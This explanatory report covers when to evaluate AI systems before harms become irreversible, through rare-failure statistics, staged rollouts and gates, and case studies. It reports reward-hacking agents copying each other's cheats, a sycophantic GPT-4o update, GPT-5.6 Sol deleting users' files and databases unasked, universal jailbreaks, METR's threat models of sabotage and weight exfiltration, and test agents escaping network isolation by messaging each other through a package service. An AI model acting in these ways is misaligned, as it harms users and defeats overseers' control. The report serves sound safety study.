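Suppose a bank's new AI fraud filter wrongly freezes some accounts, and the bank can fix this cheaply only in the first 30 days. If managers need ten days to decide and engineers need five to replace the filter, someone has to detect the problem within 15 days. A test that takes 20 days comes too late, however accurate it is. The bank could shorten the ten days by agreeing in advance which results would make it withdraw the filter.

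### Time limits in cars and machinery

Engineers already use conditions like this one. ISO 26262, the international safety standard for vehicle electronics, defines a fault-tolerant time interval. According to *Process Improvements for Determining Fault Tolerant Time Intervals* (2024), this is the minimum time between a fault and a possible hazardous event. Texas Instruments (2023) explains in its microcontroller guidance that detecting a fault and reacting to it must both fit inside the interval. If a steering fault could become dangerous after 100 milliseconds and the car needs 40 milliseconds to react, it must detect the fault within 60.

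Maintenance crews work with longer intervals. A worn bearing may vibrate for months before it breaks, and the time from the first detectable sign to the failure is called the P-F interval. ABS's *Guidance Notes on Reliability-Centered Maintenance* (2004), written for ships and offshore equipment, gives an example in which monthly inspections and a six-month P-F interval leave the crew five months to act. It recommends scheduling inspections no more than half the P-F interval apart, and closer together if repairs take a long time or the interval is uncertain. If a fault gives only minutes or hours of warning, periodic inspection probably won't work.

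These rules can be usefully applied to AI by analogy. Suppose a hospital could measure a decline in its doctors' unaided skills 12 months before the loss became permanent. If it needed seven months to respond, two to decide and five to reorganize training, it would have to test the doctors at least every five months. Testing every six months, half the 12-month interval, would be slightly too slow.

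The analogy is weakest for numerical estimates, because manufacturers can run hundreds of identical bearings until they break, but nobody can do this with a hospital's staff. *Process Improvements* notes that even for cars, engineers can record exactly when a fault occurs but rely on subjective judgment for when it becomes dangerous. Estimates of reversal windows for AI are even rougher, so evaluators should leave a generous margin.

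### The arithmetic of rare failures

Some harms take a long time to detect simply because they are rare. If a model fails with probability *p* in each interaction, independently of the others, the chance of at least one failure in *n* interactions is

*1 − (1 − p)ⁿ*

This reaches 95% when *n* is about 3/*p*. For a failure that happens once in a million interactions, evaluators would need about three million interactions. A test of 10,000 prompts has only about a 1% chance of showing it, while a rollout stage with a million interactions a day would need about three days:

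| Failure rate | Chance that a 10,000-prompt test shows it | Time for a 95% chance at a million interactions a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | Over 99.9% | 4 minutes |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10% | 7 hours |
| 1 in a million | 1% | 3 days |
| 1 in 100 million | 0.01% | 300 days |

The same rule limits what evaluators can conclude from a test with no failures. If a model completes 10,000 prompts without failing, they can be 95% confident only that its failure rate is below about 3 in 10,000. At a million interactions a day, that could still mean about 300 failures a day.

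These times also assume that somebody recognizes every failure. If users report only one in a hundred, the three-day wait becomes 300 days, and about 300 failures will have happened by then.

More traffic shortens the wait to detect a failure but doesn't reduce the number of failures that happen during it. With a million interactions a day, a one-in-a-million failure is expected to happen about three times during a three-day wait. With 100 million a day, the wait is only 43 minutes, but the expected number is still three. If the provider then takes two days to decide and act, the smaller service will have about two more failures and the larger one about 200.

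### Testing for very low failure rates

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 paper by NASA researchers Butler and Finelli, considers software that must fail no more than once in a billion ten-hour missions. At that rate, observing a single failure would take an average of 1.14 million years with one copy running, or 114 years with 10,000 copies.

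Programmers can instead fix bugs as they appear and extrapolate from the drop in failures. In one program that Butler and Finelli examined, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. On that trend, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the standard, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

Most AI systems don't need to be that reliable, and developers can run many copies of a model at once. But someone has to judge the answers, as Butler and Finelli point out about software in general, and developers often give this job to another AI model. If that model wrongly flags one safe answer in 10,000, a search through three million answers for a one-in-a-million failure will produce about 300 false alarms and three real cases.

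Developers can make testing more realistic by using real conversations. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes replaying recent ChatGPT conversations, with personal details removed, and having a new model write the next answer. The study used about 1.3 million conversations. When OpenAI compared its predictions with what happened after release, the median error was a factor of 1.5, and the worst errors were around a factor of ten. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* reports that, for GPT-5.4, the method predicted the direction of change 92% of the time when a behavior's rate changed by at least half.

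Replaying conversations also makes tests harder for a model to distinguish from real use. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of the simulated conversations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real ones and nearly all traditional test material. OpenAI says it can't expect the method to measure behaviors rarer than one in 200,000 messages. The replayed conversations also come from users of the previous model, and users may ask a more capable model for different things.

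### Forecasting failures that nobody has seen

For rarer failures, researchers can use near misses. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), a study led by Anthropic, measured how often each prompt would produce a harmful answer if sent many times. A prompt that the model refuses 9,999 times out of 10,000 will probably look harmless in a single try, but it can still produce a harmful answer. The study found that the highest of these probabilities rise in a regular way as the number of prompts grows.

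Suppose a developer tests 1,000 prompts. The most dangerous 1% each have at least a 10⁻⁶ chance of producing a harmful answer, and the most dangerous 0.1% have at least a 10⁻⁴ chance. With ten times as many prompts to find one that dangerous, the exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. If it shrinks by a third with every further tenfold increase, the worst prompt in 10,000 would have about a 1 in 460 chance of producing a harmful answer, and the worst in 100,000 about 1 in 60. The developer would have good reason to expect trouble after release without having seen a single harmful answer. (The numbers are invented. The researchers fitted the trend to the ten most dangerous prompts in each test.)

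In tests involving dangerous chemical and biological substances, researchers used 900 prompts to forecast the worst result among 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. That is accurate enough to be useful, but the timing remains very uncertain, since a failure ten times more common than expected might appear after three days instead of 30. Across the wider set of misuse tests, the method underestimated the worst-case risk 34% of the time, which is more dangerous than overestimating it.

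The method assumes that test prompts resemble those real users will send. This assumption may not hold for deliberate misuse, because attackers change their approach when it fails. The team also checked forecasts only for deployments up to 1,000 times larger than the test, while a popular chatbot may handle billions of requests.

Later methods look for rare failures more directly. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes sampling from a copy of a model that has been steered toward unsafe answers, then correcting for how much less likely the original model was to give them. This can estimate a probability of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples, whereas 500 ordinary samples would have only a 5% chance of containing an unsafe answer.

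Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, search in steps instead. They find the worst tenth of cases, then the worst tenth of those, and so on. Three steps reach the worst one in 1,000 of the original cases. The team needed as few as 200 evaluations to estimate how often models produced extremely long answers. But the prompts were artificial, and the team warns against reading the results as rates in real use. These methods can compare models before release, but a developer still needs monitoring to learn how often people are harmed.

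### Slow effects on people

More traffic does much less to speed up the detection of harms that build up over time, because data from a million people using an assistant for one day doesn't reveal the effects of using it for a year.

A larger study can detect a harm sooner if the harm grows steadily from the start. Suppose an assistant lowers doctors' average score on a skills test by half a point a month, and individual scores have a standard deviation of 10 points. If evaluators compare 100 doctors who use the assistant with 100 who don't, the margin of error is about 2.8 points, so the decline will take nearly six months to show up clearly. With 10,000 doctors in each group, the margin is 0.28 points and the decline could show up in under three weeks. But if the decline doesn't start until the ninth month, even a larger study can't detect it before then.

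Trials of chatbot companions suggest that some effects appear late. In a four-week study, distress at ending conversations rose most in the last week. A developer worried about such effects could start looking for them early by giving a few hundred people access months before everyone else. Following those people for a year would reveal more about slow harms than watching millions of people for a week.

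### Cheating that spreads among AI agents

The 3/*p* rule also assumes that one failure doesn't make another more likely. That assumption can be badly wrong when AI agents see each other's work. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes 17 experiments that gave 20,111 agents programming problems with one faulty test each. An agent could honestly submit correct code that failed the faulty test, or report the fault. It cheated if it wrote code designed to pass that test, which the instructions prohibited.

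Vaid found that 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone. Vaid then gave teams a shared record of earlier submissions. When the record showed that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94% of the agents who saw it cheated too, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. A developer could therefore run thousands of tests on these agents working alone and still greatly underestimate how often they would cheat in a team.

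In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who saw them in the record still went on to cheat. A cheat can start spreading as soon as another agent reads it, so there is very little time to act. To stop the spread, a developer would need to keep unchecked work out of the shared record or remove a cheat before other agents see it.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the work of six neighbors. In each network, one agent was set up to cheat every time and 64 to be honest. When the honest agents stayed silent, the share of other agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the cheat to 30% three rounds later. When the honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, the share was only 12% by then.

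The experiments suggest that developers can discover this problem without deploying agents on a large scale. When the shared record was empty, only two of 159 agents in teams of 256 cheated. The cheating depended on agents seeing other agents' work, and evaluators can reproduce that condition before release with a small team and one planted cheat.

It is less clear how often this would happen in real deployments. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with a faulty test. One model, Claude Opus 5.5, never cheated and reported the fault in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. The evidence is mixed on whether the habit carries over to new work. Within a single conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem, compared with 32% of those that started with an empty record. But in the large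 networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second problem.

### Abilities found after release

Ordinary use also reveals little about what a model can do with better tools and prompting. Millions of people could use a model for homework without anyone learning that it can break into a company's network when given specialized software and hours of computing time.

McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, measured how much models improve when they have longer to work and can submit more than one answer. They compared each benchmark's usual limit on tokens, the units of text a model processes, with a much larger one:

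| Benchmark | Usual limit | Larger limit | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

The gains varied a lot between models, and newer models usually did better at the larger token limits. On a set of short hacking exercises, all ten models tested were still improving at 50 million tokens, so even that test did not show the most they could do. AISI reports that models solved about 8% of its hacking tasks only when it raised the limit from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

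A low token limit can still be useful. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, AISI caps its main comparison at 2.5 million tokens per task so that it can compare models over time, and acknowledges that the cap understates what they can do. But a developer deciding whether to publish a model's weights needs a test with the limit as high as a serious attacker could afford.

Better software can also improve a model whose weights stay the same. Hugging Face's *Don't Train the Model, Evolve the Harness* (2026) describes an automated process that rewrote only the code around an open model. On legal tasks the process had not seen, the model met 80.1% of the grading criteria, up from 63.4%, and completed 5% of the tasks in full, up from 0%.

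Switching between existing software packages may achieve much less. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* tested two coding models with three packages and found that success rates differed by at most eight percentage points, mostly within the margin of error, but tokens used per solved task differed by a factor of up to 40. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues found that specialist software could sometimes match the accuracy of general-purpose software at about a hundredth of the cost. Lower costs matter for misuse even if the model becomes no more capable, because many more people can afford an attack that costs $100 than one that costs $10,000.

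Developers also keep training models after evaluators have tested them. After testing Anthropic's Mythos Preview, AISI received a newer version, which in three of ten attempts completed a simulated network attack that no model had completed before. A safety result therefore applies to one version of a model, with particular tools and a particular limit. The provider of a hosted model can repeat the test when any of these changes and restrict access if necessary.

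McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting how performance changes with computing, instead of a single score. If performance is still rising at the highest computing limit, evaluators should assume that people will find more abilities after release.

### Buxton's law

Buxton's law, named after the health economist Martin Buxton, holds that it is "always too early for rigorous evaluation until, unfortunately, it is suddenly too late". *Scenario drafting to anticipate future developments in technology assessment* explains why evaluation is hard to time. Researchers need many patients to evaluate a treatment, so hospitals may have to adopt it widely before anyone knows whether it works. But if hospitals wait for the evidence, patients may miss out on a useful treatment.

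Keyhole surgery to remove the gallbladder is a well-known example of evidence arriving late. According to *The challenges faced in the design, conduct and analysis*, a review of surgical trials, surgeons adopted the operation rapidly and haphazardly, and randomized trials came only after many surgeons were convinced it was better. They could still have gone back to the old operation, but a fair comparison had become harder to run. The operation is now standard, so this is not a case of a bad treatment becoming permanent.

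Buxton's law resembles Collingridge's dilemma but is more about losing the chance to get good evidence than about losing control of the technology. Either loss can come first in an AI deployment. For example, a school district might still be able to cancel an AI tutor after every pupil has used it, but it would no longer have a comparison group.

The review also describes a remedy proposed by a researcher named Chalmers, which is to randomize from the first patients. Chalmers argued that this is also fair to patients, since each has a chance of receiving whichever treatment turns out to be better. Providers of hosted models can randomize more easily than surgeons can, because their software can give a new feature to a random half of users, but this won't work for models with open weights.

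NICE, the body that assesses treatments for England's health service, now offers early assessments of promising devices and software. *NICE’s early value assessment* finds these useful for identifying strong candidates and rejecting weak ones, but unsuitable for borderline cases. An early AI evaluation is likely to have the same weakness, so a developer with a borderline result should plan to measure again. According to Goodman (2025), in *Defining early health technology assessment*, the founders of technology assessment in the 1960s and 1970s wanted assessors to start early and return repeatedly, with particular attention to unintended, indirect and delayed effects.

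### Detection times and reversal windows

Measuring a harm is useful only while the result can still change what happens. If detecting the harm in real use takes longer than the reversal window, the measurement has to happen before deployment. In the table below, "est." marks rough estimates of times that nobody has measured well.

| Harm | Time to detect | Reversal window | Latest useful moment to measure |
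|---|---|---|---|
| Common fault in a hosted model, such as flattery | 2–3 days for the GPT-4o update | Hours to days for users' decisions (est.); longer for the service itself | During a small trial, before full release |
| Failure in one in a million answers | 3 days at a million interactions a day, if people notice every failure | Hours to days for each person affected (est.) | Before release, by forecasting; then during the first days of use |
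| Dangerous ability in a model with open weights | Weeks of testing (est.) | Until the first download, perhaps under an hour (est.) | Before publication |
| Ability that emerges with better tools | Months to years (est.) | Hosted: until someone misuses it; open weights: none after the first download | Before release, with a high computing limit; for hosted models, again whenever tools improve |
| Cheating that spreads among agents | A few rounds of work, perhaps minutes to hours (est.) | Until another agent reads the cheat | Before agents start sharing work |
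| Emotional attachment | About 4 weeks in trials | Weeks to months (est.) | Before access begins, then within the first month (est.) |
| Loss of skill | Months (est.) | Months to years (est.) | Before access begins for the baseline, then every few months (est.) |
| An organization's dependence on one model | Days to weeks, by rehearsing a replacement (est.) | Months (est.) | Before connecting more systems to the model |

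## Staged rollouts and the gates between stages

In a staged rollout, a developer releases a system to more people, or with greater powers, at each stage, and decides after each one whether to continue. This gives the developer several useful chances to measure harm. But staging only slows the launch unless the decision points are gates, meaning that the deployment may continue only after someone has produced specified evidence.

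### Running a staged rollout

Suppose a tax agency wants to replace the hosted model that answers taxpayers' questions. The old model gives a wrong filing deadline in 1% of conversations, and the agency worries that the new one might be worse. It could proceed like this:

1. Choose the first group. The agency gives the new model to a random 5% of taxpayers. If it asked for volunteers, it would mostly get people who are comfortable with chatbots and likely to notice a mistake.
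2. Keep a comparison group. Another random 5% stay on the old model, and the agency checks their conversations in the same way. Otherwise it couldn't tell a worse model from a month in which the tax rules became more confusing.
3. Fix the measures and stopping limits in advance. The agency writes down what counts as a wrong answer and how many extra ones would end the rollout. People who set the limit after seeing the results can easily find reasons to accept them.
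4. Wait long enough. A stage has to last at least as long as the slowest harm that the agency wants it to catch. Wrong deadlines show up within days but the resulting fines take months, so the agency counts the deadlines.
5. Decide. A named official compares the results with the limits, then widens the rollout, holds it or rolls it back. After a rollback, the agency also has to write to everyone who got a wrong date.
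6. Repeat with a larger group, keeping some people on the old model for as long as possible.

The agency should also start well before the filing season, so that it has time to give the right date to anyone who got a wrong one.

### Repeated checks and false alarms

If a stage lasts five weeks, the agency will want to check the results every week, but each check is another chance to mistake luck for a real difference. When two models are equally good, a standard statistical test finds a false difference 5% of the time if the agency checks once, about 8% if it checks twice, 14% if it checks five times and 25% if it checks 20 times.

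Group-sequential limits correct this by making each check stricter, so the total stays at 5%. In 1977, Stuart Pocock proposed making every check equally strict. Two years later, Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming proposed limits that are very hard to reach at first and close to the ordinary test by the end.

Suppose the agency checks 10,000 conversations a week in each group and expects about 100 wrong deadlines in each. After *n* conversations per group, the typical gap that luck alone produces is

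*√(2 × n × 0.01 × 0.99)*

This is about 14 after the first week and 31 after the fifth. The ordinary test stops the rollout when the gap is 1.96 times the typical one. The table shows how many extra wrong deadlines, in total so far, would stop the rollout under each rule:

| Week | Ordinary test every week | Pocock | O'Brien and Fleming |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28 | 34 | 64 |
| 2 | 39 | 48 | 64 |
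| 3 | 48 | 59 | 64 |
| 4 | 55 | 68 | 64 |
| 5 | 62 | 76 | 64 |
| Chance of finding a false difference | 14% | 5% | 5% |

If the new model makes 40 extra mistakes a week, Pocock's rule would typically stop it after one week and O'Brien and Fleming's after two. If it makes 15 extra a week, the total reaches about 75 by the fifth week, which is enough to stop it under O'Brien and Fleming's rule but not quite enough under Pocock's. Pocock's rule catches large problems sooner, so it is the better choice when the harm is hard to undo.

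The 5% false-alarm rate is a convention, and rollouts don't have to follow it. Pausing a hosted model for a few days is a small disruption, so a provider can tolerate more false alarms than a drug company can. For the most serious harms, a single case might be enough to stop the rollout.

Tracking many measures increases the chance of a false alarm, just as checking many times does. If each of 20 independent measures has a 5% chance of a false alarm, there is a 64% chance of at least one. The agency could use two or three measures to decide whether to stop the rollout and the others to decide what to investigate.

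### Drug trials and late confirmatory studies

Drug regulators have used gates for decades. In the United States, a Phase 1 trial typically gives a drug to between 20 and 100 people to find a safe dose. Phase 2 tests it in up to several hundred patients for signs that it works. Phase 3 usually compares it with a placebo or an existing treatment in 300 to 3,000 patients, over one to four years. If the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) then approves the drug, Phase 4 studies look for rarer side effects. According to the FDA, only about a third of drugs that enter Phase 2 go on to Phase 3.

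In 1992 the FDA created a faster route, called accelerated approval, for drugs that treat serious diseases. A company can sell a drug based on an early sign that it works, such as a shrinking tumor, if it later runs a study to confirm that patients benefit. This worked well for imatinib, a leukemia drug that got accelerated approval in 2001 and full approval in 2003.

Requiring a follow-up trial after approval worked badly for Makena, a drug the FDA approved in February 2011 to prevent premature births. American doctors were already recommending the treatment, so few pregnant women in the US would accept a placebo, and the company recruited most participants in Russia and Ukraine. The results, released in 2019, showed that among about 1,700 women, 11.0% of those on the drug gave birth before 35 weeks, compared with 11.5% on the placebo, a difference that chance could easily explain. The manufacturer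 contested the drug's withdrawal, and it stayed on the market until April 2023, 12 years after its approval.

Makena's confirmatory study was one of many that ran late. In 2022 a government inspector counted 104 accelerated approvals with unfinished confirmatory studies, 35 of which had missed their planned completion dates. Later that year, Congress let the FDA require a confirmatory study to be under way before approval. AI developers could copy this rule. A company that promises to study emotional dependence after launching a product should recruit participants before the launch, when it has no sales that the results could threaten.

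### Gene-drive mosquitoes

The FDA could take Makena off the market, but a gene drive might keep spreading after everyone wants it to stop. A mosquito normally passes a given version of a gene to half its offspring. A gene drive copies itself onto the matching chromosome, so nearly all the offspring inherit it, and a few released insects could spread it through a wild population. Researchers hope to use gene drives against the mosquitoes that carry malaria. In a 2018 laboratory experiment, a drive that made females infertile wiped out caged populations within 7 to 11 generations.

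The World Health Organization's framework for genetically modified mosquitoes has four phases: laboratory work, confined trials, open releases of increasing size, and monitored use. In 2018 a scientific working group led by Stephanie James adapted this pathway to gene drives that can spread from a few insects. The group made the end of the cage tests a major decision point, because a small open release might not stay small. Releasing the insects on an isolated island could limit the spread, but insects can travel by wind or boat.

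Researchers have also designed gene drives that fade out after some generations. Testing one of these first would make an otherwise irreversible stage reversible, much as a developer can host a model before publishing its weights.

The research project Target Malaria started with an even safer step, releasing several thousand sterile modified male mosquitoes without a gene drive in a village in Burkina Faso in 2019. This gave its staff practice in running and monitoring a release, though it couldn't show how a gene drive would spread. In August 2025 the country's government halted the project, which had not yet released any gene-drive mosquitoes. If it had, halting the research might not have stopped the gene drive from spreading.

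### GPT-2's four releases

In 2019, OpenAI released GPT-2, a language model that could write several convincing paragraphs, in stages because it feared that people would use it for spam and disinformation. It published the weights in four sizes: 124 million parameters in February, 355 million in May, 774 million in August and the full 1.5 billion in November. OpenAI could not recall weights it had published, but at each stage it could still withhold the larger models.

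Researchers gathered some useful evidence during the nine months. A Cornell University team asked people to rate the credibility of the model's writing out of 10. The 355-million-parameter version scored 6.07, the 774-million version 6.72 and the full model 6.91, so the last increase in size added little credibility. OpenAI also built a detector that recognized about 95% of the full model's text. Other researchers found that extremist groups could fine-tune the model to produce propaganda.

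By November, OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse, but this is weak reassurance because the company couldn't monitor what people did with their copies. It also hadn't announced how much misuse would stop the next release. In August, two graduate students at Brown University had published their own version of the full model, trained with about $50,000 of cloud computing, so OpenAI could use its last gate only to withhold its own version.

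### The GPT-4o update and the wrong measure

OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025 passed all of the gates for ChatGPT, although gates should work better for a hosted model, which the company can withdraw. At the time, the safety tests that could block a launch mostly covered harm by malicious users. OpenAI said it used tests for deception and invented facts more to track progress than to block launches.

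The small user trial was unlikely to catch the flattery because OpenAI judged the trial partly by users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the update's training had included a new reward based on the same kind of feedback. The update also combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, so testing them separately would not have been enough.

The April update did well in automated tests and user trials, but a few expert testers were uneasy about it. OpenAI launched it anyway and later called that the wrong decision. The programmer Willison (2025) thought the biggest mistake was trusting those results over the testers' judgment. He is right about this update, though a company that stopped for every vague worry would release very little. A sensible compromise is to pause the rollout for a few days when testers raise such a worry, while somebody designs a test for it.

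OpenAI has since said that problems with a model's behavior can block a launch even without precise measurements. It also planned an extra "alpha" stage for some updates, in which interested users try the model first. The alpha stage could catch obvious faults, but people who volunteer to test chatbots may be less likely than others to rely on one in a crisis.

OpenAI also rolled back its GPT-4o update in stages. Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong* quotes Altman saying that free users got the old version back before paying users did. OpenAI spread the change out to avoid causing new faults. A plan for a staged rollout should therefore allow time for a staged rollback.

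### GPT-5.6's limited preview

GPT-5.6 reached the public in several steps in the summer of 2026. Sol was the most capable of its three versions.

| Stage | Date | What it revealed |
|---|---|---|
| Use inside OpenAI | Before June 26 | Sol sometimes went beyond its instructions and deleted the wrong things |
| Attacks by outside testers | From June 3 | Ways around the safeguards |
| Preview for about 20 customers | June 26 | OpenAI wanted to learn whether safeguards blocked legitimate work |
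| General release | July 9 | Users reported lost files and databases within a week |

The US government had asked for the preview. A new executive order had set up voluntary government vetting of up to 30 days (ABC News, *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review*, 2026). Altman told staff that officials were approving access "customer by customer" (McNeal, *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns*, 2026). The Commerce Department's AI testing center ran the review, and Altman said that OpenAI made "many changes" during the talks (Stan, *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 after US government approval*, 2026).

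OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes an automated search for universal jailbreaks, which are tricks that get past a model's safeguards on many different requests. The best one succeeded on 10% of a set of hacking tasks at first and on none after OpenAI strengthened the safeguards. But the UK AI Security Institute found other universal jailbreaks in every round of its own testing, often within hours, and expected to find more. OpenAI worked to fix the ones it knew about and went ahead.

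OpenAI also set the hacking safeguards to block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than with earlier models, and planned to adjust them as it learned from real use. Starting strict makes sense because OpenAI can quickly unblock a security researcher but can't undo a successful attack.

The file deletions are a different kind of failure, because OpenAI knew about the tendency before the preview began. Its *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) warned that the model was more likely than GPT-5.5 to take actions users hadn't asked for, though the rates were low. In one internal case, a user told Sol to delete virtual machines 1, 2 and 3. Sol couldn't find them, so it deleted machines 5, 6 and 7 instead, and may have destroyed unsaved work. *危！GPT-5.6会自动删文件，AI初创老板痛失整台Mac* (鹭羽, 2026) retells the incident.

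After the general release, Matt Shumer, who runs an AI startup, reported that Sol had deleted almost all the files on his Mac. The developer Bruno Lemos lost a live database after asking for test data, but had made a backup an hour earlier. Сизов (2026) points out in *Нова флагманська модель OpenAI самостійно видаляє файли* that a handful of such reports is not statistical proof that the model was at fault. Jucan (2026) reports in *OpenAI admite că noul său model mai șterge din greșeală fișierele utilizatorilor* that OpenAI confirmed the unauthorized deletions and described them as rare and as honest mistakes.

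The preview was poorly suited to finding this fault. It lasted 13 days, and government-approved organizations probably keep better backups than someone working alone on a laptop. OpenAI's test of destructive actions measured whether the model overwrote other people's changes during a task, and Sol scored about as well as GPT-5.5.

Introducing the model's powers gradually would have suited this fault better than adding users gradually. OpenAI found that the deletions usually required three conditions at once, including that the user had given Codex, its programming tool, full access to the computer. OpenAI could have released the model to everyone on July 9 but kept full access switched off for another month. It did something similar in August, when it gave ChatGPT newer versions but kept the July ones in Codex (OpenAI, *GPT-5.6*, 2026).

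### CrowdStrike's 78 minutes

Rolling back GPT-5.6 would not have restored anybody's files. The security company CrowdStrike had the same problem on a much larger scale on July 19, 2024, though no AI model was at fault. It sent a small data file to customers' Windows computers to help its software recognize new attacks, but the software could not handle the file and crashed the machines. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes.

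By then about 8.5 million computers had crashed, by Microsoft's estimate. Many could not stay running long enough to receive the corrected file, so technicians had to go to each one, restart it in a special mode and delete the bad file by hand. Airlines canceled thousands of flights. Six days later, CrowdStrike said that more than 97% of the affected systems were back online.

CrowdStrike already let customers delay new versions of its main software, but it sent these data files to everyone at once. Similar files had caused no trouble since March, and a bug in an automatic check led it to approve this one. If the company had first sent the file to 1% of the 8.5 million computers that crashed and waited an hour, about 85,000 would have crashed instead. It has since introduced staged releases for such files.

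Staging would have left computers open to new attacks while they waited for the update, but an hour's wait is short, and this fault appeared within minutes. AI providers also send out small changes, such as new standing instructions or filter settings, that can skip the gates a new model has to pass. OpenAI concluded from the GPT-4o episode that no launch is small.

### Harms that need scale

Some harms arise only when many people use a system, however carefully the developer chooses the first group. Suppose a hiring model wrongly rejects people with gaps in their work history. If one of 20 employers uses it, a carer returning to work who applies to all 20 still has 19 fair chances, but if 18 use it, she has two. A trial at one employer could find the error but would badly underestimate the harm to her once most employers use the model.

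Small stages also leave out attackers. GPT-5.6's preview customers were trusted partners, so they could show whether the safeguards interfered with honest work but not how criminals would behave. Outside testers can imitate attackers, but there are fewer of them than real attackers and they have less time. A 13-day stage is too short to reveal whether users become emotionally attached to the model or lose skills.

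To find harms that appear only when a model is widely used, a developer can sometimes concentrate a small rollout. Instead of giving a hiring model to 5% of employers across a country, it could give the model to nearly every employer in one town and compare the results with similar towns. This exposes the same number of people but shows what happens when almost all employers use the model. It is harder on that town, so the town should have a say and the developer should keep the old hiring process ready.

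### Promises made before the gate

A company also weakens a gate by promising in advance to pass it. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), published on the first day of the GPT-5.6 preview, said the company planned a general release "in the coming weeks" and advertised a faster version for July. It explained what the preview would test but did not name any result that would postpone the release. After that, a delay would have disappointed customers who had already made plans.

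OpenAI had some reason to name a date because customers were worried that government vetting would drag on. It could have announced an earliest date and the evidence it needed by then. Customers could still have planned, and a delay would have suggested that the process was working.

### Publishing less before a major release

Outsiders can help to judge whether a system should pass a gate, but only if they have recent evidence. The economist Sebastian Buhai argues in *Real Option AI* that companies have a reason to publish less just before their biggest decisions. In the model, a company privately observes the state of its technology, *z*, which changes over time:

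*dz = μ(z)dt + φ(z)dW*

Here *μ* is the predictable drift and *φ dW* is random movement. The company can change *z* in two ways. It issues a patch, which is cheap and easy to reverse, when *z* falls to a lower trigger. It makes a "pivot", a major release such as a new base model, when *z* rises to an upper trigger. A pivot costs more than a patch and is harder to reverse.

The public learns about *z* only through what the company publishes, such as test results or release notes, and each publication gives a noisy reading of *z*. Near a trigger, any new reading could make public opinion jump, which would leave the company wavering between acting and waiting. The company therefore stops publishing for a short time and then acts decisively. This produces a cycle of waiting, patching, waiting and pivoting.

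Buhai predicts that companies will publish less often just before a major release, that the results they do publish will vary less, and that both frequency and variation will jump at the release. Patches should cluster after a major release, not before it. Buhai explains how to check this against companies' release notes and safety reports, but doesn't do the check. If publication stays flat or rises before major releases, the prediction is wrong. GPT-5.6 doesn't fit the prediction neatly, since OpenAI published a long system card 13 days before the general release, but the earlier preview could count as the major release.

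In Buhai's model, companies announce their quiet periods in advance, so silence is not a bad sign. Real companies seldom do this, and outsiders can't tell a routine pause from a hidden bad result. If the model's prediction is right, outsiders will have the least fresh evidence just before the step that is hardest to reverse.

Buhai would allow quiet periods as long as they are short, announced, limited in total and staggered between companies. In the model, such periods leave the company and its buyers no worse off, but the model doesn't include harm to anyone else. The proposal also protects the flow of information only on average, whereas an evaluator may need a particular result before a particular release. A company could stay quiet in public and still give that result to an outside evaluator, who would have to receive it before the release could go ahead.

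## When company policies and laws require evaluation

A company could give an outside evaluator fresh results before each major release, but it might not unless its own policy or a law requires it. Many such rules already exist. A rule protects people best if the evaluation comes before the step that is hardest to undo and a bad result can stop that step.

Rules can require evaluation at six points:

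- During training, a developer can test unfinished versions and stop the run, although more training may soon make the results out of date.
- Before internal deployment, it can test the model before its own staff and systems start using it.
- Before outside access, it can test the model with the safeguards that customers will get.
- Before publishing a model's weights, it has its last chance to keep control of them.
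- After a major change, such as new tools or further training, it can check whether earlier results still hold.
- At fixed intervals, it can look for slow harms and for abilities that people discover over time.

### Danger before public release

Developers and outside evaluators used to concentrate their tests in the weeks before public release. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, argued in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (January 2025) that this is too late for the most powerful models, because they can do harm while only their developer is using them, or even during training.

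METR described several ways this could happen. Thieves could steal the weights, or someone inside the company could misuse a version with few safeguards. The model could also sabotage research, copy its weights to outside computers or persuade people to help it. Laboratories that study dangerous pathogens need strict security long before anyone uses the results, and METR wants the same for AI developers. It also objects to developing such models in secret, because the public then bears a risk it doesn't know about.

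In early 2025 this was mostly a prediction. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills got past the controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into part of OpenAI's research network and systems at Hugging Face, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). OpenAI had tried to isolate the agents from one another, but they left each other messages in a service for downloading software packages and reached the internet through it. The service failed on July 4, and OpenAI began its security response the next day.

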